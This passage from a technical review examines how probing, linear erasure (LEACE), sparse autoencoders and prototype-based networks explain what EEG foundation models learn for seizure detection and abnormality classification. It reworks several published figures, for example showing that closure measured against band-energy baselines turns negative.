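Many EEG features are quantities, such as the energy in the theta band, and for these it is more natural to predict the value than to separate two sets of examples. A ridge probe does this with a linear formula. If h is the activation at some layer and z the value of the feature, the probe predicts Bh + b, with B and b chosen to minimise

Σ ‖z − Bh − b‖² + λ‖B‖²

The sum runs over the training windows. The second term keeps the weights small, which stops the probe from fitting noise, and λ sets how strongly. On new windows, one measures the probe by

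R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always predicting the mean)

An R² of 1 means the probe predicts the feature exactly from the activation, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than guessing the feature's average. When R² is clearly above zero, researchers say the network *encodes* the feature.

A network can encode a feature without using it. LaBraM, one of the foundation models in the EEG-PRISM experiments, receives a code for each electrode's position. In *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) shuffled these codes and left the waveforms alone. LaBraM's representation moved by about 80% of its own length, so it encodes where the electrodes are. Yet its accuracy at recognising four kinds of imagined movement fell by only 1.2 points, from 35.4%. Chance is 25%, so accuracy had limited room to fall.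 The same test on another model, CSBrain, lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, from 44%.

To find out whether a network *uses* a feature, one has to intervene. Erasure removes the part of the activation that carries the feature, runs the rest of the network on what remains and measures how much worse the output gets. The key quantity is the cross-covariance between activation and feature,

Σₕ_z = average of (h − μₕ)(z − μ_z)ᵀ

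where μₕ and μ_z are the averages of h and z. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of Σₕ_z. These are the directions in which the activation varies together with the feature. The simplest eraser flattens the activation along them:

E(h) = h − UUᵀ(h − μₕ)

After erasure, the covariance between activation and feature is zero. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a categorical feature such as the presence or absence of artefact, no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if this covariance is zero. The proof does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and the layers after the erased one are nonlinear. A network that stays accurate after the erasure may therefore have recovered the feature nonlinearly in those later layers.

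### An audit of 63 features

The largest application of these tools to EEG is *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026), by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and four universities. They audited three foundation models, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, on five tasks: detecting depression, detecting mental stress, staging sleep, detecting seizures in the Siena dataset, and classifying windows from a Temple University collection called TUSL. Against these they set 63 hand-crafted features in six families:

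- 10 of waveform shape and size, such as standard deviation and line length (the average jump from one sample to the next);
- 16 of spectral power, such as the energy in each band;
- 11 of how power fluctuates over time;
- 7 of signal complexity;
- 5 of coupling between frequencies;
- 14 of relations between channels.

Three models, five tasks and 63 features make 945 combinations. For each one, the team trained a ridge probe at all 12 layers, picked the layer where the probe did best and erased the feature there. They froze the foundation models and trained only a linear classifier on top for each task.

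A feature counted as encoded if its R² on validation data reached 0.04 and beat two sham probes by at least 0.01. The team fitted one sham probe to the feature's values after shuffling them among the windows, and the other to random noise. Two smaller conditions concerned how clearly one layer stood out and how evenly the fit was spread over a feature's components. By these criteria, 847 of the 945 combinations (89.6%) were encoded. The R² threshold is low, since a probe can meet it while leaving 96% of the variance unexplained, but spectral features far exceeded it, with median values between 0.7 and 0.85.

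An encoded feature counted as used, or "representation-causal" in the paper's term, if it met three conditions on test data. Erasing it had to lower performance, with the 95% interval for the drop entirely above zero. The drop also had to remain significant after correction for testing 63 features at once, and to exceed the drop from erasing an equal number of random directions. Of the 945 combinations, 648 (68.6%) passed and 199 (21.1%) were encoded but not shown to be used. Fifty of the 63 features passed in all three models on at least two tasks. The team concludes, surely rightly, that a probing result should not count as evidence that a model relies on a feature unless it is paired with an intervention.

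Finally, the researchers asked how much of a network's performance the used features could account for. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on those features alone and computed

closure = (score of used features − score of random features) / (score of network − score of random features)

The random features are columns of pure noise, equal in number to the columns that the used features fill. Closure averaged 79.3% across the 15 model-task pairs. It was highest for depression, at about 99%, and lowest for stress, at about 56%.

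Taken at face value, these results strongly support the position. Three networks that no one had taught any EEG features contain most of the textbook ones and depend on most of those, and about four-fifths of their performance comes from these features. The seizure task is a good test of how far that holds.

### Seizure detection in the Siena recordings

The Siena dataset has EEG recordings from 14 adults. *CSBrain* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides them into ten-second windows from 29 channels. The audit uses the published split into training, validation and test data. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen seizure window gets a higher output than a randomly chosen seizure-free one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

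CSBrain scored 0.955, its 42 used features scored 0.817, and random features scored 0.512. Closure is therefore

(0.817 − 0.512) / (0.955 − 0.512) = 0.305 / 0.443 = 0.688

so the used features recover 69% of the network's advantage over noise. Noise is a very low floor, however. It scores about 0.5 on any two-class task, whatever the network does. The audit also reports a more demanding baseline, a logistic regression on nothing but the energy in the five standard frequency bands, summarised over the channels. It scored 0.881, well above the 0.817 of the features that the erasure test had confirmed.

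If band energies replace noise as the floor, closure becomes

(0.817 − 0.881) / (0.955 − 0.881) = −0.064 / 0.074 = −0.86

The used features recover none of what CSBrain adds to a plain measure of band energy. The same happens with the other two models.

| Model | Used features (of 63) | Their AUROC | Band energies | Network | Closure over noise | Closure over band energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
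| CSBrain | 42 | 0.817 | 0.881 | 0.955 | 0.69 | −0.86 |
| CBraMod | 32 | 0.864 | 0.881 | 0.918 | 0.87 | −0.46 |
| LaBraM | 63 | 0.840 | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.87 | −5.1 |

LaBraM's value of −5.1 looks implausible because LaBraM beats the band energies by only 0.008, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Such a small advantage also leaves little for clinical features to explain.

The 63 features include the band energies but do worse than the band energies alone, probably because of overfitting. With their summary statistics, the 63 features fill 328 columns, against 30 for the band energies, and a regression with that many columns can learn peculiarities of the training patients that do not carry over to new ones. The networks may therefore use these features despite the negative figures, which show only that closure over noise, the audit's main measure, cannot distinguish a network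 that uses many clinical features from one that does little more than measure power.

The floor matters less in sleep staging, where the used features clearly beat band energies for all three models and recover 61 to 79% of the networks' advantage even over that higher floor. On TUSL, as on Siena, band energies beat the used features every time.

Two things about the Siena data make all these figures less certain. First, the test set has very few patients. Zhou and colleagues report two, while Avramidis and colleagues, who took their recordings from the same published split, count four. With either number, a gap of 0.064 between two simple models could easily reverse with different patients. Second, CSBrain's 0.955 is higher than the 0.908 that Zhou and colleagues report, although they trained the whole network on the task and the audit trained only a linear layer. One would expect training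 the whole network to give the higher score, and the audit doesn't explain why it didn't.

### Why every feature counts as used by LaBraM

On Siena, all 63 features passed the test of use in LaBraM, but they are very unlikely to make 63 separate contributions. The median fall in AUROC was 0.025 for spectral features, 0.024 for waveform features, 0.028 for fluctuation over time, 0.025 for complexity, 0.030 for coupling between frequencies and 0.021 for relations between channels. These six families are very different, yet their effects were almost the same. Multiplying each median by the size of its family also gives a total of about 1.6, while LaBraM's whole advantage over chance is only 0.39. The 63 tests probably measured mostly the same contribution.

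Amplitude is the obvious candidate because standard deviation, root-mean-square voltage, peak-to-peak voltage, line length and the energy in every band all rise with it. Amplitude also most readily produced a seizure label in the networks of Gabeff and colleagues.

A small calculation shows how a correlated feature passes the test without being used. Suppose a network's seizure score is simply the amplitude a. Its representation holds a and an unrelated quantity u, each with variance 1. Let line length be 0.8a + 0.6u. The network never computes line length, but an eraser for it removes the direction (0.8, 0.6). What then remains in the place where a used to be is

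a − 0.8 × (0.8a + 0.6u) = 0.36a − 0.48u

which has a correlation of only 0.6 with amplitude. The score gets much worse, and line length counts as used.

The audit team checked for this problem within each family. They grouped features with a correlation of 0.8 or more, kept only the feature with the largest drop from each group, and found that the family totals hardly changed. But standard deviation, band energy and wavelet variance all track amplitude, and the check did not compare them because they belong to different families (waveform, spectral and fluctuation over time, respectively).

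The audit's eraser makes matters worse because, to save computation, it skips whitening, the step in which LEACE rescales the activation to vary equally in every direction before choosing what to remove. The difference can be large. Suppose an activation has two independent parts, h₁ with variance 100 and h₂ with variance 1, and a feature z = 0.1h₁ + h₂, so that both parts contribute equally to its variance. Their covariances with z are 10 and 1, so the unwhitened eraser removes a direction that is almost entirely h₁ and leaves 0.02% of that part's variance, while LEACE leaves half. Both methods make z unreadable to a linear probe, but the unwhitened eraser does far more damage if later layers use h₁ for another purpose.

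For almost any feature, an unwhitened eraser tends to remove the directions that vary most. The random control does not, so it is easy to beat. Most features in the audit have six components (the mean, spread, maximum and so on over the channels), so the control removes six random directions out of 200, which carry 3% of the variance on average.

A better control is an eraser built from a feature's values after shuffling them among the windows. Chance covariances will also be largest where the activation varies most, so this sham eraser targets the same directions. The team built this control and another from random noise, and checked whether a probe could still read the feature after erasure. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* states in its main text that the controls together rule out drops with any other cause. According to its appendix, though, only the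 random-direction control affects whether a feature counts as used, and the other results are just recorded. It would be interesting to know how many of the 648 survive a comparison with the shuffled eraser.

The statistics also favour large groups of weak effects. The team resampled windows rather than patients, so the intervals measure how stable a drop is across windows from the same few people. With 14,252 test windows, even a very small drop can be reliably above zero, and the team set no minimum size for a drop to count. With 128 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/129, so under the correction for 63 tests, no feature can pass unless at least nine others also pass. A network that relied on a single feature would therefore appear to rely on none.

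Some of the largest effects in the audit may not reflect the erased features either. On TUSL, erasing any one of six features from LaBraM lowered its macro-F1 by the same amount, from 0.700 to 0.171. Macro-F1 is an average over classes that combines missed cases with false positives. In a task with three classes, a network gets about 0.17 if it puts every window in the same class. The erasure probably pushed the activation so far from anything the later layers received in training that those layers stopped working.

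### Whether better erasure would settle it

Whitening and stricter controls would help, but some of the difficulty would remain even with a perfect linear eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a feature that is either present or absent and a two-class task.

Suppose erasure has truly removed the feature, in the sense that the average activation for seizure windows is the same with or without it, and likewise for seizure-free windows. Call these two averages m₁ and m₀. Let π₁ be the share of seizures among windows with the feature, and π₀ the share among windows without it. The difference in average activation between windows with and without the feature is then

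(π₁ − π₀) × (m₁ − m₀)

Ordinary erasure forces this difference to zero. If the feature is more common in seizures, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so erasure must either destroy m₁ − m₀, the linear signal that separates seizures from everything else, or leave the feature readable among windows of the same class.

He et al. found the second outcome in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the tube and the diagnosis are correlated. After LEACE erased the tube from the representations of three foundation models, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. They propose erasing the feature separately within each class, which recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE.

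Nearly every feature worth testing in a seizure detector is more common in seizures, which is why neurologists care about it. So if performance drops after ordinary erasure, either the network used the feature or the eraser also removed some of the seizure signal. The proof covers linear readers and yes-or-no features, but the audit erases continuous features in the middle of a nonlinear network, so the proof doesn't show how much of any particular drop is spurious. It would be feasible on the Siena data to erase features within classes, and to erase amplitude first to see which other features still matter.

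The present evidence supports the claim that the three networks encode many of the standard features used to describe EEG, and that removing the directions associated with groups of these features generally worsens the networks' performance. It does not support claims about single features, such as "LaBraM uses permutation entropy to detect seizures".

Another way to study named features is to add them to the EEG. Avramidis and colleagues trained a linear seizure classifier on the representation of each of five foundation models, then inserted artificial waveforms into seizure-free Siena windows. One was a rhythm that slowed from 10 to 3 Hz as it grew, a fair imitation of an evolving seizure. Another was 3 Hz spike-and-wave, and the control was noise of the same power. In LaBraM, the slowing rhythm raised the seizure probability by 0.131 and spike-and-wave by 0.055, but the noise raised it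 by 0.115. In REVE, the two patterns each raised it by about 0.1, while the noise lowered it by 0.05.

LaBraM's classifier thus responded about as much to added power as to the patterns that define a seizure, which fits the suspicion that the 63 features it uses are mostly the same feature. Avramidis and colleagues caution that they had few Siena patients and used only linear classifiers on frozen models. Even so, this kind of test is more persuasive to a clinician, because she can look at the altered EEG and judge whether it should have changed the classifier's answer.

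### The features on the list

The audit has several limits, which are acknowledged in the paper. The probe and the eraser are both linear, and the eraser only approximates LEACE. Several features are fast substitutes for the standard versions. For instance, "sample entropy" actually measures how irregular the signal's slope is. The list of features is not exhaustive, and the findings apply only to these three models and five tasks. A model's use of a feature also does not imply a biological mechanism.

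For seizure detection, the gaps in the list matter most. None of the 63 features measures evolution in frequency, shape or place, or the rate of periodic discharges, and none detects muscle artefact. Because the team summarised every feature over the channels, none can distinguish the left temporal region from the right. The audit uses the terms of EEG signal processing, which only partly overlap with those a neurologist writes in a report. The fault is in the list rather than the method, because the same probes and erasers would apply if experts labelled a few hundred windows for evolution or chewing artefact, as they had for Madsen and colleagues' periodic discharges.

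A longer list of features would still include only those somebody had thought of. On TUSL and stress detection, the used features did not account for between about a quarter and a half of the networks' advantage over noise. Part of that remainder may come from combinations of known features that a logistic regression cannot form, and part may come from unnamed patterns, which one can look for only with a method that needs no labels in advance.

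## The case for sparse autoencoders as an inventory of what the network has learned

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can list the recurring patterns in a detector's activations. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active units, called latents, from a dictionary of hundreds or thousands. Because the SAE needs no labels, its dictionary can contain patterns that nobody thought to look for, such as the effect of a loose cable on one make of amplifier, and patterns unwelcome to the developers, such as traces of the patient's age or medication.

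The clearest statement of this case comes from outside medicine, in *Position* by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026). They distinguish between tasks that start with a known concept and tasks that end with the discovery of one. SAEs have done badly when the concept is known. In one evaluation they review, of 113 text-classification tasks, a classifier trained on SAE latents did not beat one trained directly on the language model's activations. In another, with 500 concepts, logistic regression and plain prompting both did better than SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave SAEs a lower priority.

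Peng and colleagues reply that there are many good ways to find a concept one can already name, but that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary helps when the question is which concepts matter. An "unknown" concept in this sense can be a familiar one whose importance nobody had recognized. Every EEG technician knows what chewing looks like, for example, but learning that it caused a third of a ward's false alarms would still be a discovery.

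### Many patterns in few numbers

LaBraM represents each second of each channel with 200 numbers. These numbers can encode many more than 200 patterns, as long as only a few patterns occur at once. Each pattern has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap somewhat. This is called superposition. Because each of the 200 numbers contributes to many patterns, examining them one at a time reveals little.

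An SAE tries to recover the directions. For an activation a, the TopK version computes

z = TopK(W_enc × (a − μ)/σ, k)

â = W_dec × z + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the training data. The encoder W_enc computes a score for each latent, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_dec holds one direction per latent. Its output â is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's score, plus a constant b. Training minimises the average squared difference between â and the standardised activation. An older version allows any number of latents to be active but adds a penalty, λΣ|zᵢ|, to the loss, which encourages sparsity but doesn't guarantee it.

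A small example leaves out the standardisation and the constant. Let the network have two activations and the dictionary three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. For the activation (3, 4), the three scores are 3, 4 and

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5

With k = 1, only the third latent fires (is active), and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) reconstructs the activation exactly. Without the third latent, the closest reconstruction would be 4 × (0, 1) = (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. If (3, 4) and its multiples are common in the data, training will tend to give that combination its own latent.

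With k = 2, the same dictionary does worse. The second and third latents both fire, and the reconstruction is (3, 4) + (0, 4) = (3, 8), because their directions overlap and the encoder counts the shared part twice. Training can reduce this problem by making the encoder differ from the decoder. But according to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), theory guarantees that a single pass will recover the right latents only if the directions overlap little. EEG patterns are unlikely to meet that condition, since spike-and-wave discharges and plain delta activity, for instance, both contain slow waves.

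TopK also makes exactly k latents fire on every input, even a second of flat signal, so a latent's firing means little unless its score is high.

In a small dictionary, unrelated patterns have to share latents, while a large one may contain many dead latents, which never fire, and may divide concepts too finely. *Glyph* (2026), which applies an SAE with 8,192 latents to clinical data, notes that standard TopK training tends to produce narrow features and miss broader ones. A neurologist looking for "slowing" might find a dozen latents for slowing in particular places and none for slowing in general. *Glyph* addresses this by requiring small portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the data on their own, which forces them to capture the broad concepts. Training the same SAE twice also does not give quite the same dictionary, as *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured in a small language model.

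### Three networks that recognise an abnormal EEG

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) attached a TopK autoencoder to a transformer trained on neural data. The most complete inventory for clinical EEG comes from a later paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026), which covers REVE, LaBraM and SleepFM. SleepFM is a foundation model pretrained on overnight sleep studies, which record the heart, muscles and breathing as well as the brain.

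They used recordings from 3,036 children and adults, made with a device from BrainCapture, a company that employs several of them. Of the recordings, 917 were abnormal, and about 700 of those showed epileptiform discharges. They fine-tuned each network to distinguish abnormal from normal EEGs in 60-second windows, then trained a separate SAE on each layer.

| Network | Pretraining data | Layers | Activations per token | AUROC, original | AUROC, reconstructed |
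|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 585,000 hours of sleep studies | 3 | 128 | 0.954 | 0.951 |
| REVE | 60,000 hours of EEG | 22 | 512 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| LaBraM | 2,500 hours of EEG | 12 | 200 | 0.939 | 0.933 |

The SAE rewrites one token at a time. In REVE and LaBraM, a token covers one second of one channel. In SleepFM, it covers one second averaged over all channels, so a SleepFM latent cannot show which side of the head a pattern came from.

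For the last column, the team replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. The figures are averages over the layers, and the largest drop in AUROC at any single layer was 0.017, in LaBraM. The dictionaries therefore preserve the information needed for this task. They could still be losing rare patterns, because a pattern in one recording out of a thousand hardly affects the AUROC. This matters for anyone tracing occasional false alarms.

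The team then compared the latents with five labels: abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. They tested statistically whether each latent was more active when a label applied, correcting for the number of latents. A latent counts as *separable* if it is associated with one concept, *entangled* if it is associated with several, and *dead* if it is inactive or uninformative about the labels.

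They repeated the count for seven dictionary sizes, from 1 to 64 times the number of activations, and for each layer chose the size that maximised

share of separable latents − share of dead latents

An expansion factor of 8 worked best in 15 of REVE's 22 layers and two of SleepFM's three, giving 4,096 latents for REVE and 1,024 for SleepFM, with 64 active at a time. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues take this as evidence that one recipe suits all three networks. The evidence is thin for LaBraM, where a factor of 8 worked best in only three of 12 layers, and factors of 1 and 2 worked best in three layers each.

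The "dead" category is a bigger problem for the idea of an inventory. A latent that fired reliably on loose electrodes would be uninformative about age, sex, medication and abnormality, so it would count as dead, like a latent that never fires. The selection rule subtracts the dead share and so favours dictionaries with the fewest unnamed patterns. But finding unnamed patterns is the main reason to use an SAE instead of a probe. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline "verifies rather than discovers". This limitation comes from how they used the dictionary, and someone could still examine the unnamed latents in the same SAEs.

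### Steering one concept without disturbing another

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also tested whether they could remove one concept from the representation and leave another intact. They used a form of steering that has five steps.

1. Find the concept direction v with a linear classifier, as in TCAV, and rank the latents by how closely their decoder directions align with it, |v · wᵢ|.
2. Compute each latent's average score in a reference group, for example all normal windows.
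3. Take an abnormal window, replace the scores of the top-ranked latents with those averages, and decode the result.
4. Use two fixed probes to measure how readable the target concept and an off-target concept still are. The off-target concept is age when the target is abnormality, and abnormality in all other cases.
5. Repeat while increasing the fraction f of replaced latents from 0 to 1.

The measure of selectivity is the area between the two curves:

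Δ = ∫₀¹ [AUROC_off-target(f) − AUROC_target(f)] df

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues subtract from Δ the average area obtained by replacing latents in random order, because any damage may lower one probe faster than the other. Suppose that, with the ranked order, the age probe averages 0.60 over the sweep and the abnormality probe 0.85, so Δ is 0.25. If random order gives averages of 0.75 and 0.80, its area is 0.05, and the excess selectivity is 0.20. If the ranked order had instead lowered both probes to 0.60, which the team calls a "wrecking-ball" intervention, the excess would be −0.05.

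They sort the results into three regimes:

- *Encoded and steerable.* The probe reads the concept well beforehand, and the excess is clearly positive. Examples are abnormality and age in SleepFM's second and third layers, and anti-seizure medication in LaBraM's last layer.
- *Encoded but not steerable.* The probe reads the concept well, but the excess is close to zero. This is the case for abnormality in all the REVE layers that they single out as representative. Psychiatric medication in SleepFM's first layer and age in LaBraM's fourth are the wrecking-ball cases.
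- *Weakly encoded.* The probe's AUROC is below 0.7 before any steering, so there is little to remove. Sex falls here in all three networks.

The 0.7 is the only numerical boundary, and deciding whether an excess is "close to zero" is partly a matter of judgement.

The contrast between SleepFM and REVE is the most useful result for a hospital. The two networks classify EEGs about equally well, so accuracy figures alone would not have shown that in SleepFM, but not in REVE, one can largely remove information about abnormality while keeping information about age.

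The cause of the excess near zero is less certain. The two concepts may collapse together, which suggests entanglement, or neither may change until most of the dictionary has been replaced, which would happen if hundreds of REVE's latents each carried some information about abnormality. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also do not compare their method with removing v from the activation, which requires no dictionary. That comparison is important given how SAEs have fared on known concepts in language models. The probes also measure what remains readable in the representation, not what the network's classifier would output.

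To show the effect of steering in clinical terms, the team trained a small network to convert activations into a frequency spectrum. It accounts for 77 to 82% of the variance in amplitude. In one abnormal adult EEG, they replaced up to 164 of the 1,024 latents in SleepFM's second layer with their averages for normal windows. Delta and theta power fell, the missing alpha peak returned, and the spectrum matched the normal range from 0.5 to 45 Hz.

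A neurologist can follow this much more easily than a list of latents. But the method itself produces some of the match, because the new scores are averages over normal EEGs. The SAE also normally keeps only 64 scores, so replacing 164 gives the decoder a combination it never received in training.

The spectrum is also limited for seizures because the converter could not recover phase, which describes how waves at different frequencies line up in time. Without phase, one cannot redraw the waveform, so the spectrum can show that slow activity decreased but not whether a spike preceded each slow wave. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues attribute the loss of phase to pretraining that discards precise timing, but they say a more powerful decoder might help.

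### What happens when the dictionary grows

If an entangled latent merely reflects a shortage of space, as in the toy case with k = 1, a larger dictionary should help. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (Thapa, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. SleepFM-2 succeeds SleepFM, and the two papers share some authors. Thapa, Sun and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders at seven depths of the network, with dictionaries from 128 to 8,192 latents, and compared the latents with five groups of labels: sleep stage, brief events such as spindles and arousals, demographics, severity of sleep apnoea, and 16 diseases.

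Thapa and colleagues improve on the earlier count by separating latents that never fire from those that fire but match no label. In the smallest dictionaries, a substantial share of the latents that matched at least one group were entangled, and this share fell steadily as the dictionary grew. They conclude that the entanglement in small dictionaries comes from limited capacity and is not a property of the network.

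A falling share does not establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. If 40 of 100 labelled latents are entangled in one dictionary and 200 of 2,000 are entangled in a larger one, the share falls from 40% to 10% while the number of entangled latents increases fivefold. Counting by group also hides some entanglement, because a latent that responds to both age and sex belongs only to "demographics" and counts as separable.

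In a second analysis, Thapa and colleagues compared directions instead of counting latents. They computed a direction for each concept by averaging the latents' scores over examples of the concept and subtracting the overall average. They then measured the cosine between pairs of directions, where 1 means that two concepts change the latents in the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. Slow waves and deep sleep had a cosine of 0.90, which is expected because slow waves define deep sleep. The average was 0.20 for concepts from the same group and 0.04 for concepts from different groups, which suggests that the network represents demographics mostly separately from disease. A few pairs from different groups could still be closely linked despite the low average.

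The diseases overlapped with one another much more. Their average cosine was 0.55, and the cosine between atrial fibrillation and heart failure was 0.82. These two conditions often occur in the same people, which may be enough to explain their overlap.

At every dictionary size, most latents matched none of the labels, which supports the argument that named concepts cover only a small part of what a network represents. A neurologist who spent two minutes naming each of 8,192 latents would need about 270 hours. In language models, researchers ask another language model to read the texts that activate a latent and suggest a name, but EEG researchers have no equally established shortcut. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) demonstrates that larger edits to the EEG tend to produce larger reactions in the latents whatever they remove,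 so removing a rhythm to see which latents react may not be a reliable way to name them.

### From an inventory to an alarm

A hospital could review only part of the dictionary. It could run the detector on its own recordings, collect the false alarms and look for latents that fire much more strongly in them than elsewhere. If one latent dominated 30 of 50 false alarms, a technician could inspect the segments where it fired most strongly and might recognise chewing. The hospital could then add a filter, ask the developer for a correction, or at least warn its staff.

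Research on other medical signals suggests that parts of this are feasible. *CADENCE* (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on about 150,000 electrocardiograms and showed where on the trace individual latents fired. One fired on the irregular baseline typical of atrial fibrillation, including in an example from an outside dataset. For intensive-care records, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) lists 479 latents that were active more than 1% of the time. Of these, 385 had a statistically significant association with the risk of death, 223 with a higher risk and 162 with a lower one. The list does not show which latents the model used for its predictions.

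For a single alarm, one can calculate how much each latent contributed if the detector ends with a weighted sum. Suppose its score is u · a + c, where u holds the weights and c is a constant. Replacing a with the SAE's reconstruction gives

score ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (u · wᵢ) + constant

so latent i contributes zᵢ(u · wᵢ). The clinician could see the three or four largest contributions, each with a few EEG segments in which that latent fired strongly. REVE and LaBraM, as Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues fine-tuned them, do end by averaging their tokens and taking a weighted sum, so the formula should work well for their last layers. In earlier layers, the contributions would only be approximate.

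It is reasonable to think that an SAE could identify the causes of a seizure detector's false alarms, but no published study appears to have tested this. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues explain networks that label EEGs as normal or abnormal, and most of their abnormal recordings show discharges that can occur between seizures. Thapa and colleagues nearly have the necessary parts. A linear classifier on SleepFM-2's activations reached an AUROC of 0.978 on CHB-MIT, a public collection of seizure recordings from children, but the team trained its SAEs on sleep studies and did not apply them to that classifier.

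### Age and abnormality in the same latent

Entanglement would make such an explanation hard to interpret at the bedside. In the toy case, let the first activation measure slowing of the EEG and the second the patient's age. Suppose the detector's score is the first plus half the second, and the alarm sounds above 4. For the activation (3, 4), the score is 3 + 2 = 5, so the alarm sounds. With k = 1, the explanation lists only the third latent, with a contribution of

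5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 5

A neurologist who looked at that latent's examples would find slow EEGs from elderly patients. She would probably call the latent "slowing", see slowing in her patient's trace and accept the alarm. The explanation gives her no way to find out that the slowing contributes only 3, which is below the threshold, and that the same EEG from a younger patient would not have set off the alarm.

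In this example, the network represents slowing and age separately but the dictionary merges them, so a better dictionary would solve the problem. If the network stored only their sum, no dictionary could separate them, and the developer would have to retrain the network. If nearly all the elderly patients in the training data had slow EEGs and hardly any young ones did, training would have done little to teach either network the difference, and the developer would have to collect recordings from other patients.

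A detector can have good reason to link age with abnormality. A 6 Hz rhythm at the back of the head is normal in a one-year-old but abnormal in an awake adult, so a good detector should take age into account. Using treatment as evidence is harder to defend. Patients who take anti-seizure drugs are more likely to have seizures, so a detector that recognised the drugs' effect on the EEG could raise its score for every treated patient, whether or not they were having a seizure at that moment.

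If a concept is steerable, a clinician could in principle test whether the alarm depends on it. For age, software would replace the age latents' scores with the averages for young adults and recompute the detector's output. Results from Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues suggest this might work in SleepFM's later layers. It would be unreliable in LaBraM's fourth layer, where removing age also removed much of the information about abnormality. But their measure averages over many windows, and nobody has checked whether the test gives the right answer for an individual patient.

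Hospitals can find some of these problems without examining the network. They record patients' ages and prescriptions, so they can compare false-alarm rates between young and old patients, or between treated and untreated ones. An SAE is worth the extra effort mainly for properties that nobody recorded, such as a loose cable or a patient chewing.

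## The case for detectors that decide by comparison with example EEGs

Saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders explain a network through a separate calculation after training. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and Brandon Westover, a neurologist at Harvard Medical School, want to avoid that step. Their groups build networks that classify an EEG by comparing it with stored examples, which clinicians can also see.

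Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* that explanation methods applied to an already trained network only approximate its reasoning, and that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output. A clinician with two conflicting maps cannot tell which to believe. A detector that decides by comparing an EEG with examples can show the comparison it used, so they call its explanation perfectly faithful. This is true of the comparison, but not of the earlier layers, which convert the EEG into a form the network can compare.

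### From an EEG to a class score

The design comes from image recognition. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced a network that identifies a bird by matching parts of a photograph, such as the head or the wing bars, with learned parts of training photographs and adding up the weighted similarities. Barnett and colleagues' network, ProtoPMed-EEG, compares whole 50-second EEG segments rather than parts. It has six classes: seizure, lateralised and generalised periodic discharges, lateralised and generalised rhythmic delta activity, and "other", which includes normal EEG.

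Its first layers convert each ten seconds of EEG into 255 numbers, so a segment becomes a vector f(x) of 1,275 numbers. The team copied these layers from SPaRCNet, an earlier black-box network for the same classes, and trained them further. They then added 45 prototypes, each a vector of the same length. The similarity between the segment and prototype pⱼ depends on the angle between the two vectors:

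sⱼ = 64 × f(x) · pⱼ / (‖f(x)‖ ‖pⱼ‖)

It is 64 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score for class c is a weighted sum,

score for c = Σⱼ hⱼ꜀ × sⱼ

where hⱼ꜀ is the weight that connects prototype j to class c. A final step turns the six scores into probabilities.

Thirty of the prototypes, five per class, start with a weight of 1 for their own class and −1 for the others. The other 15 are dual-class prototypes meant for EEGs on the ictal-interictal continuum. There is one for each pair of classes, with a starting weight of 1 for both. Barnett and colleagues observe that slow lateralised periodic discharges typically match a single-class prototype, while faster ones tend to match the dual-class prototype for that class and seizure. If this holds up, it is useful, because discharges at 2 Hz are more worrying than those at 1 Hz.

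During training, a prototype is a vector that need not correspond to any EEG. A step called projection replaces each prototype with the vector of the most similar segment among 10,641 training segments that at least 20 experts had labelled. The clinician therefore sees the exact EEG that the network uses. After projection, the team adjusts only the class weights.

The screen shows the patient's EEG beside the three most similar prototypes, with the experts' votes for each. Under each prototype are its similarity (apparently without the factor of 64), its weight for the predicted class and the product of the two. In a published screenshot, the products are

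0.911 × 0.430 = 0.39

0.900 × 0.371 = 0.33

0.760 × 0.548 = 0.42

The third prototype is the least similar of the three but contributes the most because its weight is higher. A clinician can follow this arithmetic without training in machine learning. The other 42 prototypes also raise or lower the score, so these three explain only part of it.

### ProtoPMed-EEG and its black-box counterpart

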